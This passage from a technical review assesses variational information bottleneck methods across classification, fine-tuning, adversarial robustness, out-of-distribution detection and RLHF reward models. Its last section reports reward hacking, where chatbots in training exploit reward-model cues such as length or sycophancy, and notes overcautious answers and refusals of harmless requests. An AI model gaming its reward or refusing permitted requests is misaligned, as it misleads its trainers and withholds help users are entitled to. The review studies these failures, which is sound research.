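The test error is lowest for β between about 0.001 and 0.01 and rises sharply above that range. Alemi and colleagues explain that above it the code holds less than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, the information needed to distinguish ten equally common digits. Some digits must then share codes, so no decoder can separate them.

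In the best range, the KL term is 10 to 100 bits, well above the 3.3 bits that the labels require. Any part of the KL term above 16 bits, the limit for this training set, is mismatch with the prior. Even so, the best networks on this test seem to keep much more information than the label alone.

The experiment also suggested a way to choose β without a validation set. At intermediate values of β, averaging the predictions from 12 noisy codes gave a lower error than using one code. Test results were best roughly where this advantage disappeared, and one could look for that point using only the training images. Alemi and colleagues mentioned the idea but did not study it much.

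### ImageNet

For ImageNet, "Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" trains a small VIB network on the recorded outputs of an existing image network, rather than training a whole image network with the penalty. The existing network, Inception-ResNet-v2, classifies 80.4% of the validation images correctly, and its second-to-last layer produces 1,536 numbers for each image. The VIB network takes these numbers as input and has two layers of 1,024 units before the noisy code.

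| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network, unmodified | 80.4% |
| Small network without noise or penalty | 78.75% |
| Small network with noise, β = 0 | 78.87% |
| Small network with noise, β = 0.01 | 80.12% |

The middle two rows are nearly equal, so allowing noise does little without the penalty. Adding the penalty improves the result by 1.25 points, which is good evidence that it reduces overfitting in new layers placed on top of fixed features.

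But the original network gets 80.4% from the same 1,536 numbers with a single linear layer, so the extra layers were not needed, and the penalty mostly recovered accuracy that they had lost. The features also came from a network already trained on the ImageNet labels without an information penalty, so the experiment cannot show whether training a full network with VIB would help. Alemi and colleagues blame the remaining shortfall on too little training or poor settings; they had carried most of the settings over from MNIST. VIB also did worse than the unmodified network in Weingarten and colleagues' later comparison.

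The best VIB model had a KL term of about 45 bits per image, compared with over 10,000 at β = 0. Over roughly a million training images, the information the representation carries about the image cannot exceed about 20 bits. Much of the 45 and nearly all of the 10,000 must therefore come from mismatch between the prior and the average distribution of the encodings. The penalty does compress the representation, but the information falls by far less than the difference between the two KL values.

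### Fine-tuning language models on few examples

An information penalty should be most useful when a network has many features and few examples to learn from, as in fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset. In *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021) used BERT, a 2018 language model that turns a sentence or a pair of sentences into a vector of 768 numbers. They passed this vector through a few small layers and a noisy code before the classifier, and trained everything together with the VIB loss.

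The first three tasks come from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and have about 2,500 to 5,800 training examples each. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the bottleneck penalty raised accuracy from 67.9% with plain BERT to 70.5%. Weight decay, which here pulls the weights towards their pretrained values instead of towards zero, raised it to 68.6%, and dropout lowered it to 65.8%. On STS-B, which tests how well a model rates the similarity of two sentences, the penalty raised the correlation with human ratings from 84.9 to 87.6. With a larger BERT, the gain on RTE was 2.7 points, but the gains on the other two tasks were under one point.

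They then cut four larger datasets to between 200 and 6,000 training examples. The task in SNLI and MNLI is to identify how two sentences are logically related, and in IMDB and Yelp it is to identify whether a review is favourable. The table gives VIB's accuracy minus that of the best alternative, in percentage points. The alternatives were plain BERT, dropout, weight decay and Mixout, a method that randomly resets weights to their pretrained values during training.

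| Dataset | 200 examples | 1,000 examples | 6,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | +2.19 | +1.06 | −0.42 |
| MNLI | +2.84 | +0.70 | +1.11 |
| IMDB | +1.86 | +0.02 | −0.16 |
| Yelp | +0.64 | +0.66 | −1.05 |

With 200 examples, VIB comes first on all four datasets, but with 6,000, dropout beats it on three of them. The direction of the results is consistent, but the individual margins are imprecise. Each figure is based on three runs, and at 200 examples a method's results often varied by one or two points between runs.

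Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested how much of this gain comes from the penalty by setting β to zero on the GLUE tasks, which keeps the extra layers but removes any incentive to add noise. On RTE, this version scored 69.6%, so the layers alone account for 1.7 of the 2.6 points gained. They account for about four fifths of the gain on STS-B and just over half on MRPC. The penalty adds between 0.5 and 0.9 points. The dropout and weight decay baselines lacked the extra layers, so they were compared with a network that was already better before any information was penalised. There is no such test for the runs with 200 examples, where the gains are largest.

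The tuning also favoured VIB. In the experiments with reduced datasets, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried 22 settings for VIB (11 code sizes, each with two values of β), compared with four for dropout, seven for weight decay and nine for Mixout. They used validation data to choose the settings, and the paper describes shrinking only the training sets. If the validation sets kept their full size, they held 5,000 to 10,000 labelled examples, far more than someone with 200 training examples would have.

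The same advantage affects their most striking figures. They tested models trained on 6,000 SNLI examples on 15 datasets for related tasks, selecting the settings separately for each dataset using labelled examples from it. On average, VIB beat plain BERT by 5.5 points, and weight decay beat plain BERT by 1.0. A method with 22 combinations of settings gains more from this selection than one with seven, and plain BERT gains nothing.

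### Unbalanced classes

In many real image collections, a few classes have hundreds of examples and most have only a handful. A classifier trained on such "long-tailed" data does well on the common classes but badly on the rare ones. *Mixture of Balanced Information Bottlenecks for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Lan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combined a bottleneck with re-balancing, which adjusts the loss so that rare classes count for more.

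On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet whose classes have between 5 and 1,280 training images, a small network trained with ordinary cross-entropy reached 34.8% accuracy. Re-balancing alone raised this to 41.3%, and adding the bottleneck raised it about two more points, to 43.2%. The bottleneck helped more on classes with fewer than 20 images, where it raised accuracy from 17.0% to 21.7%. On iNaturalist 2018, which has 8,142 classes, accuracy was 69.8% with re-balancing alone and 72.7% with both. A version that applies the bottleneck at three depths of the network did slightly better still.

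It is doubtful that these two points are evidence for an information penalty. The method has no prior and no KL term of the VIB kind. It computes features v and from them a code z, trains a classifier on each, and penalises the difference between the two sets of predictions. This is a form of self-distillation, in which one part of a network learns to match the output of another. Lan and colleagues argue, following earlier work, that closing the gap between I(v;Y) and I(z;Y) also removes information unrelated to the label. But if z is an exact copy of v, the gap is zero and the predictions can agree perfectly, even though the code has discarded nothing. The term encourages the code to keep information about the label but does not penalise it for keeping other information.

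On ImageNet-LT, the classifier that reads the features before the bottleneck scored 43.1%, and the one that reads the compressed code scored 42.1%. Averaging the two classifiers gave the final figure of 43.2%. These scores also suggest that compression isn't the source of the gain, since we would otherwise expect the classifier that reads the code to do better.

### Comparisons with tuned baselines in 2026

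*Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the penalty more cleanly by comparing networks that differ only in their KL terms, so the extra layers cannot explain the result. It repeats the main experiments with ten random seeds. One version uses the standard VIB penalty, and another adds a second penalty in the same form as CEB's, with a separate prior for each class.

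CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The experiment on it used a ResNet-50, a common image network, and only 20 training images per class. The figures are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added regulariser | 56.0% |
| Dropout | 55.5% |
| Strong weight decay | 55.5% |
| Label smoothing | 57.1% |
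| Centre loss | 58.0% |
| Standard VIB penalty | 58.0% |
| Both KL penalties | 58.0% |

The standard penalty gains almost two points over the network without it and nearly one over label smoothing, but it only ties with centre loss, which penalises the squared distance between an image's features and the average for its class. The simplest version of CEB has almost the same formula, as the previous section showed. Drawing the codes of each class together seems to help here, whether or not one derives the penalty from information theory.

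The effect was larger on BloodMNIST, a set of microscope images of blood cells. With 160 training images, the two penalties together raised balanced accuracy from 63.5% to 72.2%, and in a separate set of runs they beat centre loss by 2.4 points. The gain over no penalty was 1.6 points with all 11,959 training images and 3.4 points with only 32. The benefit does not always grow as the data shrink, because a network needs enough examples to learn which information to keep.

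Zhang and colleagues chose the strengths of the rival methods on validation data, an improvement on most earlier comparisons. They also used different KL weights for each amount of data, some as specific as 0.000667, which suggests they tuned their own method carefully. They kept all 1,712 validation images even when training on only 160 or 32 images, so a practitioner with that few labels could not tune any of these methods as well.

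Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, found that VIB can be less accurate than a two-step method even with fairly little training data. They trained small image networks on 5,000 images from each of four datasets, at eight values of β from 0.005 to 0.5. The two-step method trains a network with ordinary cross-entropy, freezes it, and then trains a small encoder to compress its output at each β. It was more accurate than VIB on every dataset at every β. The average difference was 1.6 points at β = 0.005 and became much larger as VIB approached collapse.

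The VIB networks were better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave were closer to how often they were right. At β = 0.005, the average error in these probabilities was about 0.03 to 0.04, compared with about 0.1 for the two-step method. The experiment's values of β were all above the 0.001 that worked best on MNIST, so it provides little evidence about mild penalties. It does show that a strong penalty can prevent a network from learning good features, even when a code of the same kind could hold the information the network needs.

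The exact value of β may not matter much when the penalty is mild. *EIB-Net* (2026) trains a detector of AI-generated images with β = 0.001, which it describes as a common default. The detector's validation accuracy was 97.2% at that value and stayed within half a percentage point of that when β was ten times smaller or ten times larger.

### Use in practice

The penalty is most useful when there are only a few hundred to a few thousand labelled examples. In controlled comparisons at that scale, the penalty itself usually adds between half a point and two points, though it adds more on the blood-cell images. With more data, the gain over a well-chosen alternative often disappears. The evidence that it helps with unbalanced classes is weaker, because the best recent result there comes from a loss that does not penalise information. The penalty could plausibly help with noisy labels too, but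 none of these accuracy comparisons tested that. Wu and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels measured when a VIB network stops learning, not whether it beats a tuned classifier.

Standard classifier training does not include VIB. The experiments of Lan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use cross-entropy with weight decay and a falling learning rate as the baseline, and test the bottleneck as an addition. VIB is probably left out because a gain of a point or less with ample data does not justify the work of choosing β and a code size.

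The method is still used for more specialised tasks. *WaterVIB* (2026) applies it to hiding watermarks in images, and lists earlier uses in model compression, interpretability, video analysis and the alignment of language models. In some of these uses, the goal is to discard information, with accuracy only as a constraint. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations*, use a VIB-style loss to alter images so that only one chosen classifier can still classify them accurately. On CIFAR-100, that classifier kept an accuracy of up to 72%, while every other classifier they tried fell below 2%.

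## Do they withstand attacks, corrupted images and unfamiliar inputs?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Alemi and colleagues expected VIB to help because the noise in its code makes it harder for a small, peculiar change to reach the decoder. Fischer later added that if the penalty shrinks the fragile features of an image, an attacker has to change them much more to get the same effect.

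Most attacks use the network's gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign attack (FGS) takes one step, moving every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns the image to within the permitted distance whenever a step exceeds it. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong class. Researchers measure the change by its largest effect on any one pixel (L∞) or by its Euclidean length (L2). Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly after an attack.

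### The first results

On the first 1,000 MNIST test images, the Carlini–Wagner attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary network to 0%, and dropout did not help. VIB networks did much better over a broad range of β. But they were also surprisingly robust when β was close to zero, where there is almost no compression, so some of the robustness could not have come from the information penalty. Alemi and colleagues attribute the robustness at low β to the roughly quadratic function that their noisy encoder and decoder compute together.

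They then attacked the ImageNet classifiers described in the previous section, trying to make each one label photographs of other things as "soccer ball".

| Classifier | Attacks that reached the target | Average L2 change | Average L∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network without noise or penalty | All | 6.45 | 0.18 |
| Original network, unmodified | All | 14.43 | 0.44 |
| VIB, β = 0.01 | 17 of 30 | 43.27 | 0.92 |

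All 30 attacks made the VIB network choose a wrong class, including the 13 that failed to make it answer "soccer ball". Its robust accuracy was therefore zero against an attacker who only wants a mistake. The attack did need a larger change, but this is evidence of robustness only if the attack found the smallest change that would work.

### CEB against adversarial training

Fischer and Alemi made a much stronger claim for CEB. They compared it with adversarial training, the standard defence, which alters images to fool the network throughout training and teaches it to classify them correctly. This usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Madry and colleagues published in 2017 classifies 87.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.5% for the same network trained normally.

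Of Fischer and Alemi's 25 CEB networks, the 17 with ρ of at least 1 learned the task. Their accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 93.9% to 95.1%, about the same as the 94.4% of an otherwise identical network trained with cross-entropy. Under an L∞ attack, the cross-entropy network's accuracy fell to 8%, while many of the CEB networks beat an adversarially trained network, even though that network had been trained on this type of attack. Under an L2 attack, CEB networks kept over 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for the cross-entropy network and 45.7% for the adversarially trained one. Robustness generally rose with compression.

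This robustness involves no loss of accuracy only when the CEB networks are compared with an ordinary network that lacks batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations during training. With that layer, the ordinary network reached 97.3% on unaltered images, about three points more than without it. Fischer and Alemi removed the layer because small CIFAR-10 networks that used it were far less robust. CEB networks of this design that included it rarely kept more than 10% accuracy under L∞ attacks.

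### Gradient obfuscation

If a network that has never trained on attacks resists them better than one that has, the result could be a breakthrough, or the network could be preventing the attack from finding adversarial examples that exist. PGD can find an adversarial example only if the loss slopes towards it. If the loss is almost flat around an image, or so jagged that the local slope is misleading, PGD doesn't reach a misclassified image even when one lies a short distance away. This is called gradient obfuscation, and a better search removes the apparent robustness.

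Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) tested for it in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. Alexander Alemi, the lead author of the VIB paper, was a co-author. The team trained new VIB networks on MNIST, using code based on the original, and again found large gains under FGS.

One of these gains must overstate the networks' robustness. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same plain grey by setting each pixel to 0.5. A pixel of 0.9, for example, drops by 0.4, and a pixel of 0.1 rises by 0.4. No classifier can do better than guessing on identical images, which on ten digits means about 10% accuracy. Some VIB networks scored well above that, so the gradients the attack followed must have pointed in poor directions.

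Korshunova and colleagues then ran PGD repeatedly, starting each time from a different random point near the image. At ε = 0.2, enough restarts reduced the VIB networks' robust accuracy to zero. At ε = 0.1, restarts could reduce it below that of an ordinary network.

Before testing CEB on CIFAR-10, Korshunova and colleagues found that some of their ordinary networks beat the adversarially trained network's 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a single start. The ordinary networks had no defence, so the attack was clearly missing adversarial examples. The researchers replaced it with a sequence of stronger attacks from two methods, AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, which use several loss functions, up to 200 steps and up to ten restarts. With a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, the ordinary networks' accuracy fell to 0%. The CEB networks' accuracy varied widely with the random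 seed used in training, and the best kept 15.8%. Its loss was very flat around the test images that the researchers plotted.

So CEB may provide a little real robustness, or the attack may still have been imperfect. Korshunova and colleagues call their results inconclusive on whether bottleneck models are more robust than undefended ones. They did not attack Fischer and Alemi's original networks, which had a different design, so they have not disproved the exact figures reported for those networks. But those figures came from 20-step PGD, the kind of attack that had made undefended networks look more robust than they were, so they are no longer good evidence that CEB can replace adversarial training.

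### The evidence from transferred attacks

Fischer had already checked for gradient masking in the CEB paper. He trained a larger CIFAR-10 network at ρ = 0, and it beat the adversarially trained network at every size of L2 attack and most sizes of L∞ attack. He then tested it on adversarial images built for two other networks, a less compressed CEB network and the adversarially trained one. These attacks don't use the tested network's gradients, so masking those gradients cannot make them fail. The CEB network resisted them even better than it resisted direct attacks, and Fischer concluded that it was not masking its gradients.

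Comparing transferred images with direct attacks can expose obfuscation but can't rule it out. If the transferred images had done more damage, the direct attacks would have been failing. The direct attacks did more damage, but that is expected with or without obfuscation, because images designed to fool one network often fail on another. A better direct search might still succeed, since Fischer's direct attacks had only seven steps. The restarts that Korshunova and colleagues used are a more demanding test.

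### Why compression need not remove fragile features

Korshunova and colleagues also built a problem simple enough to analyse fully, with two classes and two features. The first feature lies between −10 and 10, and its sign always matches the class. An attacker usually has to change it a lot to flip its sign. The second feature lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the class nine times in ten. A shift of 1 is enough to flip its sign.

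An ideal bottleneck would keep only the sign of the first feature. Storing the sign of either feature takes 1 bit, but the first provides 1 bit of information about the class and the second only 0.53. Yet the VIB classifier the researchers trained relied on both features, and shifting the second by 1 caused errors that a classifier using only the first would have avoided. The researchers suggest that the cause could be the training algorithm, the approximate loss or the competition between its two terms, but they don't know which.

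In other problems, even an ideal bottleneck would keep the fragile features. Korshunova and colleagues also tested VIB on an example from earlier work, in which one robust feature matches the class 95% of the time and 100 weak features each lean slightly towards it, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features identifies the class 99.9% of the time, so a code that preserves all the information about the class has to use them. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.6 can make them all lean towards the wrong class. The information bottleneck penalizes the number of bits a code keeps, which doesn't measure how far an attacker must move a feature. VIB did beat a linear classifier on this problem, but only when it classified from noisy codes instead of their means.

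### Later tests of bottleneck classifiers

Qian, Chen and Huang (2021), in *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference*, also found that VIB alone could not withstand PGD attacks. To address this, they added adversarial training and targets from a second network.

Other researchers have continued to report large gains in robustness, but mostly against attacks that don't settle the question. In the ImageNet experiments of Weingarten and colleagues, FGS with a perturbation limit of ε = 0.1 succeeded on 68.9% of images against the unmodified network and on 53.5% against VIB at β = 0.01. But when they raised ε to 0.5, its success rate against the unmodified network fell slightly, to 67.7%. A larger limit still allows every smaller perturbation, so a good attack can't do worse with it. FGS was evidently missing adversarial examples even on a network with no defence.

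Weingarten and colleagues also attacked BERT classifiers of film reviews with two programs that misspell words or replace them with synonyms. These programs search by trying out changes, so a misleading gradient is not an obvious explanation when an attack fails. The synonym attack succeeded on every review against ordinary BERT, on 41.6% against VIB at β = 0.001, and on 28.4% against Weingarten and colleagues' own loss. At β = 0.1 it succeeded on 99.1% against VIB, so more compression removed almost all of the benefit. The bottleneck models classified each review from a single noisy code, and that randomness can disrupt a search that compares the model's outputs for slightly different texts. Averaging over many codes would show how much the randomness contributed to the lower success rates.

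Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication*, compared bottlenecks placed near the input with bottlenecks placed near the output, and found that the later ones were generally more robust. With a late bottleneck in one CIFAR-10 network, the one-step FGS attack lowered accuracy by 34 points, while Carlini–Wagner, which searches over many steps, lowered it by only 6.5. That gap is suspicious, although the two attacks made changes of different sizes. Some of the reported falls for undefended networks, at 87 to 89 points, exceed the average starting accuracy of about 85%, so they may be measuring something other than lost accuracy. Neither this study nor Weingarten and colleagues' used AutoAttack or a similar set of strong attacks.

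### The same dispute over β-VAE

β-VAE has no classes to confuse, so an attacker alters an image to make the decoder rebuild something else, such as a shoe instead of a shirt. A stronger KL penalty might be expected to prevent this, because it makes the code noisier and forces the decoder to tolerate small shifts.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, made this argument precise. They call a model r-robust to a change in the input if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within a distance r of the usual one. For small changes, they proved that this holds for any change whose length is below approximately

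σ_min × Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖.

Here σ_min is the smallest standard deviation among the coordinates of the code, and ‖J‖ measures how quickly the mean of the code moves as the image changes. The chance that an unaltered image is rebuilt within r despite the noise is p, and Φ⁻¹ converts it to a number of standard deviations. If σ_min = 0.1, p = 0.84 and ‖J‖ = 0.5, the safe distance is about 0.2. With the same p, it would be about 1 if σ_min = 0.3 and ‖J‖ = 0.3.

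A larger β pushes the standard deviations towards 1, which helps, but the added noise also scatters the reconstructions. This lowers p, and the guarantee disappears once p reaches one half. In experiments, models with more noise and a less sensitive encoder typically had larger safe distances. Methods designed for disentanglement, including β-VAE, tended to produce such models.

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) attacked VAEs directly in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* and got a less encouraging result. They trained the models on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with β from 0.5 to 10. For each of 500 pairs of images, they looked for a small change to one image that would give it the same code as the other.

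As β rose, the altered image's code stayed closer to the original's, so by that measure the encoder became more robust. But even at large β, a small change to the input made the reconstruction look more like the target than like the original. One likely reason is that a strong penalty brings all the codes closer together (the average KL term fell from 15.1 nats at β = 1 to 3.9 nats at β = 10), so a shorter distance between two codes can still separate a shirt from a shoe. Raising β was therefore not a reliable defence for the output, which is what matters to a user. It also made the model fit test images less well, raising their negative log-likelihood from 233.9 to 250.6.

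In *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* (2020), Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues argue that VAEs are vulnerable to attack because the loss controls the encoder only on the data, and a deliberately altered image lies outside the data. The KL term penalises the codes of training images, but the encoder can still give very different codes to images that are almost identical to them. The researchers therefore added a training term that discourages large changes in the code when the input changes slightly. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020), largely the same group trained the encoder to be consistent on images generated by the decoder, which also made its codes less sensitive to attacks. In both papers, the robustness came from a separate term in the training objective that serves a different purpose from the information penalty.

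### Ordinary corruptions and clean accuracy

The criticism of Fischer and Alemi's attacks doesn't apply to their results on corrupted images. Fog, blur and sensor noise don't depend on the network's gradient, so gradient obfuscation cannot inflate those results.

Fischer and Alemi trained 86 networks on ImageNet, 6 with cross-entropy and 80 with CEB at ten values of ρ. The networks differed in depth, width and whether they used AutoAugment, which alters training images in varied ways. Unlike the VIB experiment on ImageNet, this one applied the penalty while training the whole network. For each design, they reported the CEB network that was most accurate on unaltered test images. Its accuracy was 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points higher than with cross-entropy, and the gain was largest for the wide networks.

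They tested the same networks on two harder collections. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to the ordinary test images. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that expose common weaknesses of image classifiers, such as relying on texture. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50 trained without AutoAugment.

| Test images | Cross-entropy | CEB |
|---|---|---|
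| Unaltered | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 71.3% | 65.4% |
| Frost | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Motion blur | 66.3% | 64.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 96.8% | 94.9% |

CEB's improvement on noisy images is nearly five times its improvement on unaltered ones, so the benefit is more than a general rise in accuracy. AutoAugment helped more than CEB, lowering the error on Gaussian noise to 59.8% with cross-entropy alone. Across the designs, CEB also improved networks that already used AutoAugment. On ImageNet-A, CEB improved on a very poor baseline, and even the CEB network classifies only about one image in 20 correctly.

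Fischer and Alemi used the test images to choose the best of ten CEB networks, then compared it with a single cross-entropy network. This favours CEB, but probably by only a few tenths of a point, which is less than the gain of 1.2 to 1.8 points. A bigger weakness is that the experiment doesn't include other regularisers, such as centre loss or label smoothing, so the gain could come from drawing examples of the same class together and have little to do with limiting information.

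Fischer's own experiments show a similar pattern in clean accuracy. On Fashion MNIST, both VIB and CEB beat an ordinary network, and CEB beat VIB at every ρ. On CIFAR-10, the best of three networks reached 97.51% at ρ = 0, compared with 97.06% for the best of three at ρ = 5. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10.1, a second test set for the same ten classes, where the accuracies were 93.6% and 91.9%. Fischer also gave the Fashion MNIST training images random labels, which the networks could only memorise. Ordinary networks began to do so after about 40 passes through the data, while VIB and CEB networks with ρ below 6 had learned nothing after 100.

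### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on clothing will still assign a picture of a handwritten digit to one of its clothing classes, often with high confidence. The usual way to catch this is to measure the entropy of its predicted probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many classes. With VIB, the KL term for the individual image provides a second signal and takes almost no extra computation. If training fits the prior to the codes of the training images, an unusual image should tend to get a code where the prior has little probability, which makes its KL term high.

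Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, tested this on Fashion MNIST with a code of only three coordinates and a learned prior made of 200 Gaussians. They mixed the ordinary test images with unfamiliar ones and measured how well each signal separated the two. Each score below is the chance that a signal ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. "Rescaled" means that they divided the ordinary network's class scores by 100 before turning them into probabilities. This is called temperature scaling and needs no retraining.

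| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network, entropy | Ordinary network, rescaled | VIB, entropy | VIB, KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 73.2% | 88.9% | 83.2% | 92.7% |
| Clothing, mirrored left to right | 66.0% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 68.7% |
| Clothing, upside down | 85.6% | 92.1% | 86.4% | 89.7% |

The KL term does better than the ordinary network's entropy in every comparison. Against the rescaled network, it does better in two comparisons and worse in two. The KL term is therefore a useful signal, but these results give little reason to switch to VIB. None of the methods does well on mirrored clothing images, which differ from the training images mainly in details such as the direction shoes point.

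The KL term and the entropy also detect different problems. An image of a handbag with an unusually long handle had a high KL term, although the network classified it correctly with high confidence. Other images had a low KL term but a prediction split between two classes, because they showed normal but ambiguous clothing. Entropy was better at identifying the network's mistakes on ordinary test images, scoring 91.2% against the KL term's 84.7%. VIB's probabilities were also better calibrated than those of the ordinary network, which was overconfident.

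Detection can fail when VIB compresses too heavily, but seems to suffer little when it compresses too lightly. When Fischer repeated the test with a four-coordinate code, VIB at ρ = 4 (β of about 0.02) detected noise, digits and upside-down clothing perfectly. With heavier compression, at ρ = 0 (β = 0.5), it scored 52.7% on upside-down clothing, barely better than guessing, while CEB at the same ρ scored 90.7% and an ordinary network's entropy scored 88.6%. The heavily compressed VIB networks were also less accurate, and Fischer concluded that they had lost information needed for the task.

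Fischer found that the KL term could also flag images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, with scores of 98.7% or more. But the attack was designed only to change the predicted class. An attacker who knew about the detector could include the KL term in the search for images that are misclassified without being flagged. Fischer notes that earlier detection methods proved vulnerable to adversarial attack.

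## Does the penalty help reward models and control policies?

Ordinary training can expose a network's weaknesses much as an attacker does. Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network, the reward model, scores the chatbot's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model gives credit for something irrelevant, such as length, the chatbot will tend to learn to exploit it over thousands of training steps. Similar problems arise when a network scores how well a simulated character imitates a person, or when a game-playing program relies on details of the levels it trained on. In each case, researchers have added a VIB-style penalty, hoping to remove the irrelevant detail from the code.

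### How a reward model goes wrong

The training data for a reward model are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a person's choice of the better one. The network reads each answer separately and gives it a score, r. A standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If a reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, it gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, which is 0.31 if the person chose A. A reward model is therefore a two-class classifier, and VIB applies to it almost unchanged.

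People often prefer detailed answers, and detailed answers tend to be long, so a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length itself. This does little harm on ordinary test data, where longer answers still tend to be more detailed. But a chatbot in training can make its answers longer without adding detail. The reward model's score then keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists sycophancy and discrimination among the other cues that reward models exploit.

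The usual remedy also involves a KL divergence, but a different one from VIB's. It penalises the chatbot for giving words different probabilities from those it gave before reinforcement learning. This "drift penalty" limits how much the chatbot can exploit the reward model, but also how much it can improve.

### InfoRM

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put the bottleneck inside the reward model. A language model reads the prompt and answer, and an extra layer turns its final features into the means and standard deviations of a noisy code z. A small decoder g then computes the score from z. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

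−log P(w preferred to l) + β [KL(w) + KL(l)],

where the scores are g(z_w) and g(z_l), and each KL term compares the code for that answer with a standard Gaussian. The paper starts from the conditional information that CEB penalises, but then bounds it by the whole of I(X;Z), so the loss it arrives at is VIB's.

Miao and colleagues tried codes of 32, 64 and 128 coordinates and β of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and got the best results with the largest of each. A β of 0.1 is a heavy penalty here, because a reward model that ignores its input has a loss of only 0.69. A code can bring the total loss below that only if its two KL terms sum to less than 6.9 nats.

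Such a penalty won't necessarily remove length bias. If people chose the longer answer more often than not, length carries information about the label, and the bottleneck objective rewards keeping it. Wu and colleagues' formula for noisy labels gives a rough guide. If a yes-or-no cue is the only useful feature and matches the person's choice 60% of the time, the network should keep it only when β is below 0.04. If it matches 70% of the time, the limit is 0.16. With β at 0.1, the penalty would therefore remove the weaker cue and keep the stronger one, whether the cue was length or a real sign of quality. The penalty would remove a strong length cue only if other features in the code made it redundant.

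Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation where a large reward model replaced the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, flipping 25% of them in one version, and then trained a language model against each smaller model. With a standard reward model, the score from the large model eventually fell while the score from the smaller one kept rising, especially with flipped labels. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising. InfoRM also did better than a standard reward model with a drift penalty, at every penalty strength they tried.

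They then trained Vicuna-7B, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, on real human preferences. Anthropic's dataset has one part about helpfulness and another about avoiding harm. A separate task used Reddit posts with summaries, and AlpacaFarm provided prompts from outside the training data. OpenAI's GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost; the rest were ties.

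| Opponent | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Standard with drift penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| Several reward models combined | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
| Reward models with averaged weights | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

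InfoRM wins more often than it loses in every comparison, though its lead over averaged weights on AlpacaFarm is negligible. Miao and colleagues tried several learning rates and drift penalties for the other methods and reported the settings that did best against InfoRM, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap.

But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the penalty. The standard reward model computes its score with a single linear layer, whereas InfoRM also has a noisy code and a small decoder. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, extra layers of this kind accounted for more than half of the apparent gain from VIB. The results for different values of β show that the penalty's strength matters, but the fair baseline is a network with the same layers and β set to zero.

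Chatbots trained with InfoRM gave much shorter answers than those trained with the standard reward model, and they refused harmless requests less often. These results fit the claim that the bottleneck removes irrelevant cues, but reducing over-optimisation by other means would probably also shorten answers.

### Using the code to detect over-optimisation

InfoRM's code can also serve as a warning signal during training. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag answers that were overcautious, off the point or repetitive. In InfoRM's code, most of the flagged answers lay far from the answers the chatbot gave before reinforcement learning. Outliers in a standard reward model's features were a much less reliable sign of these faults.

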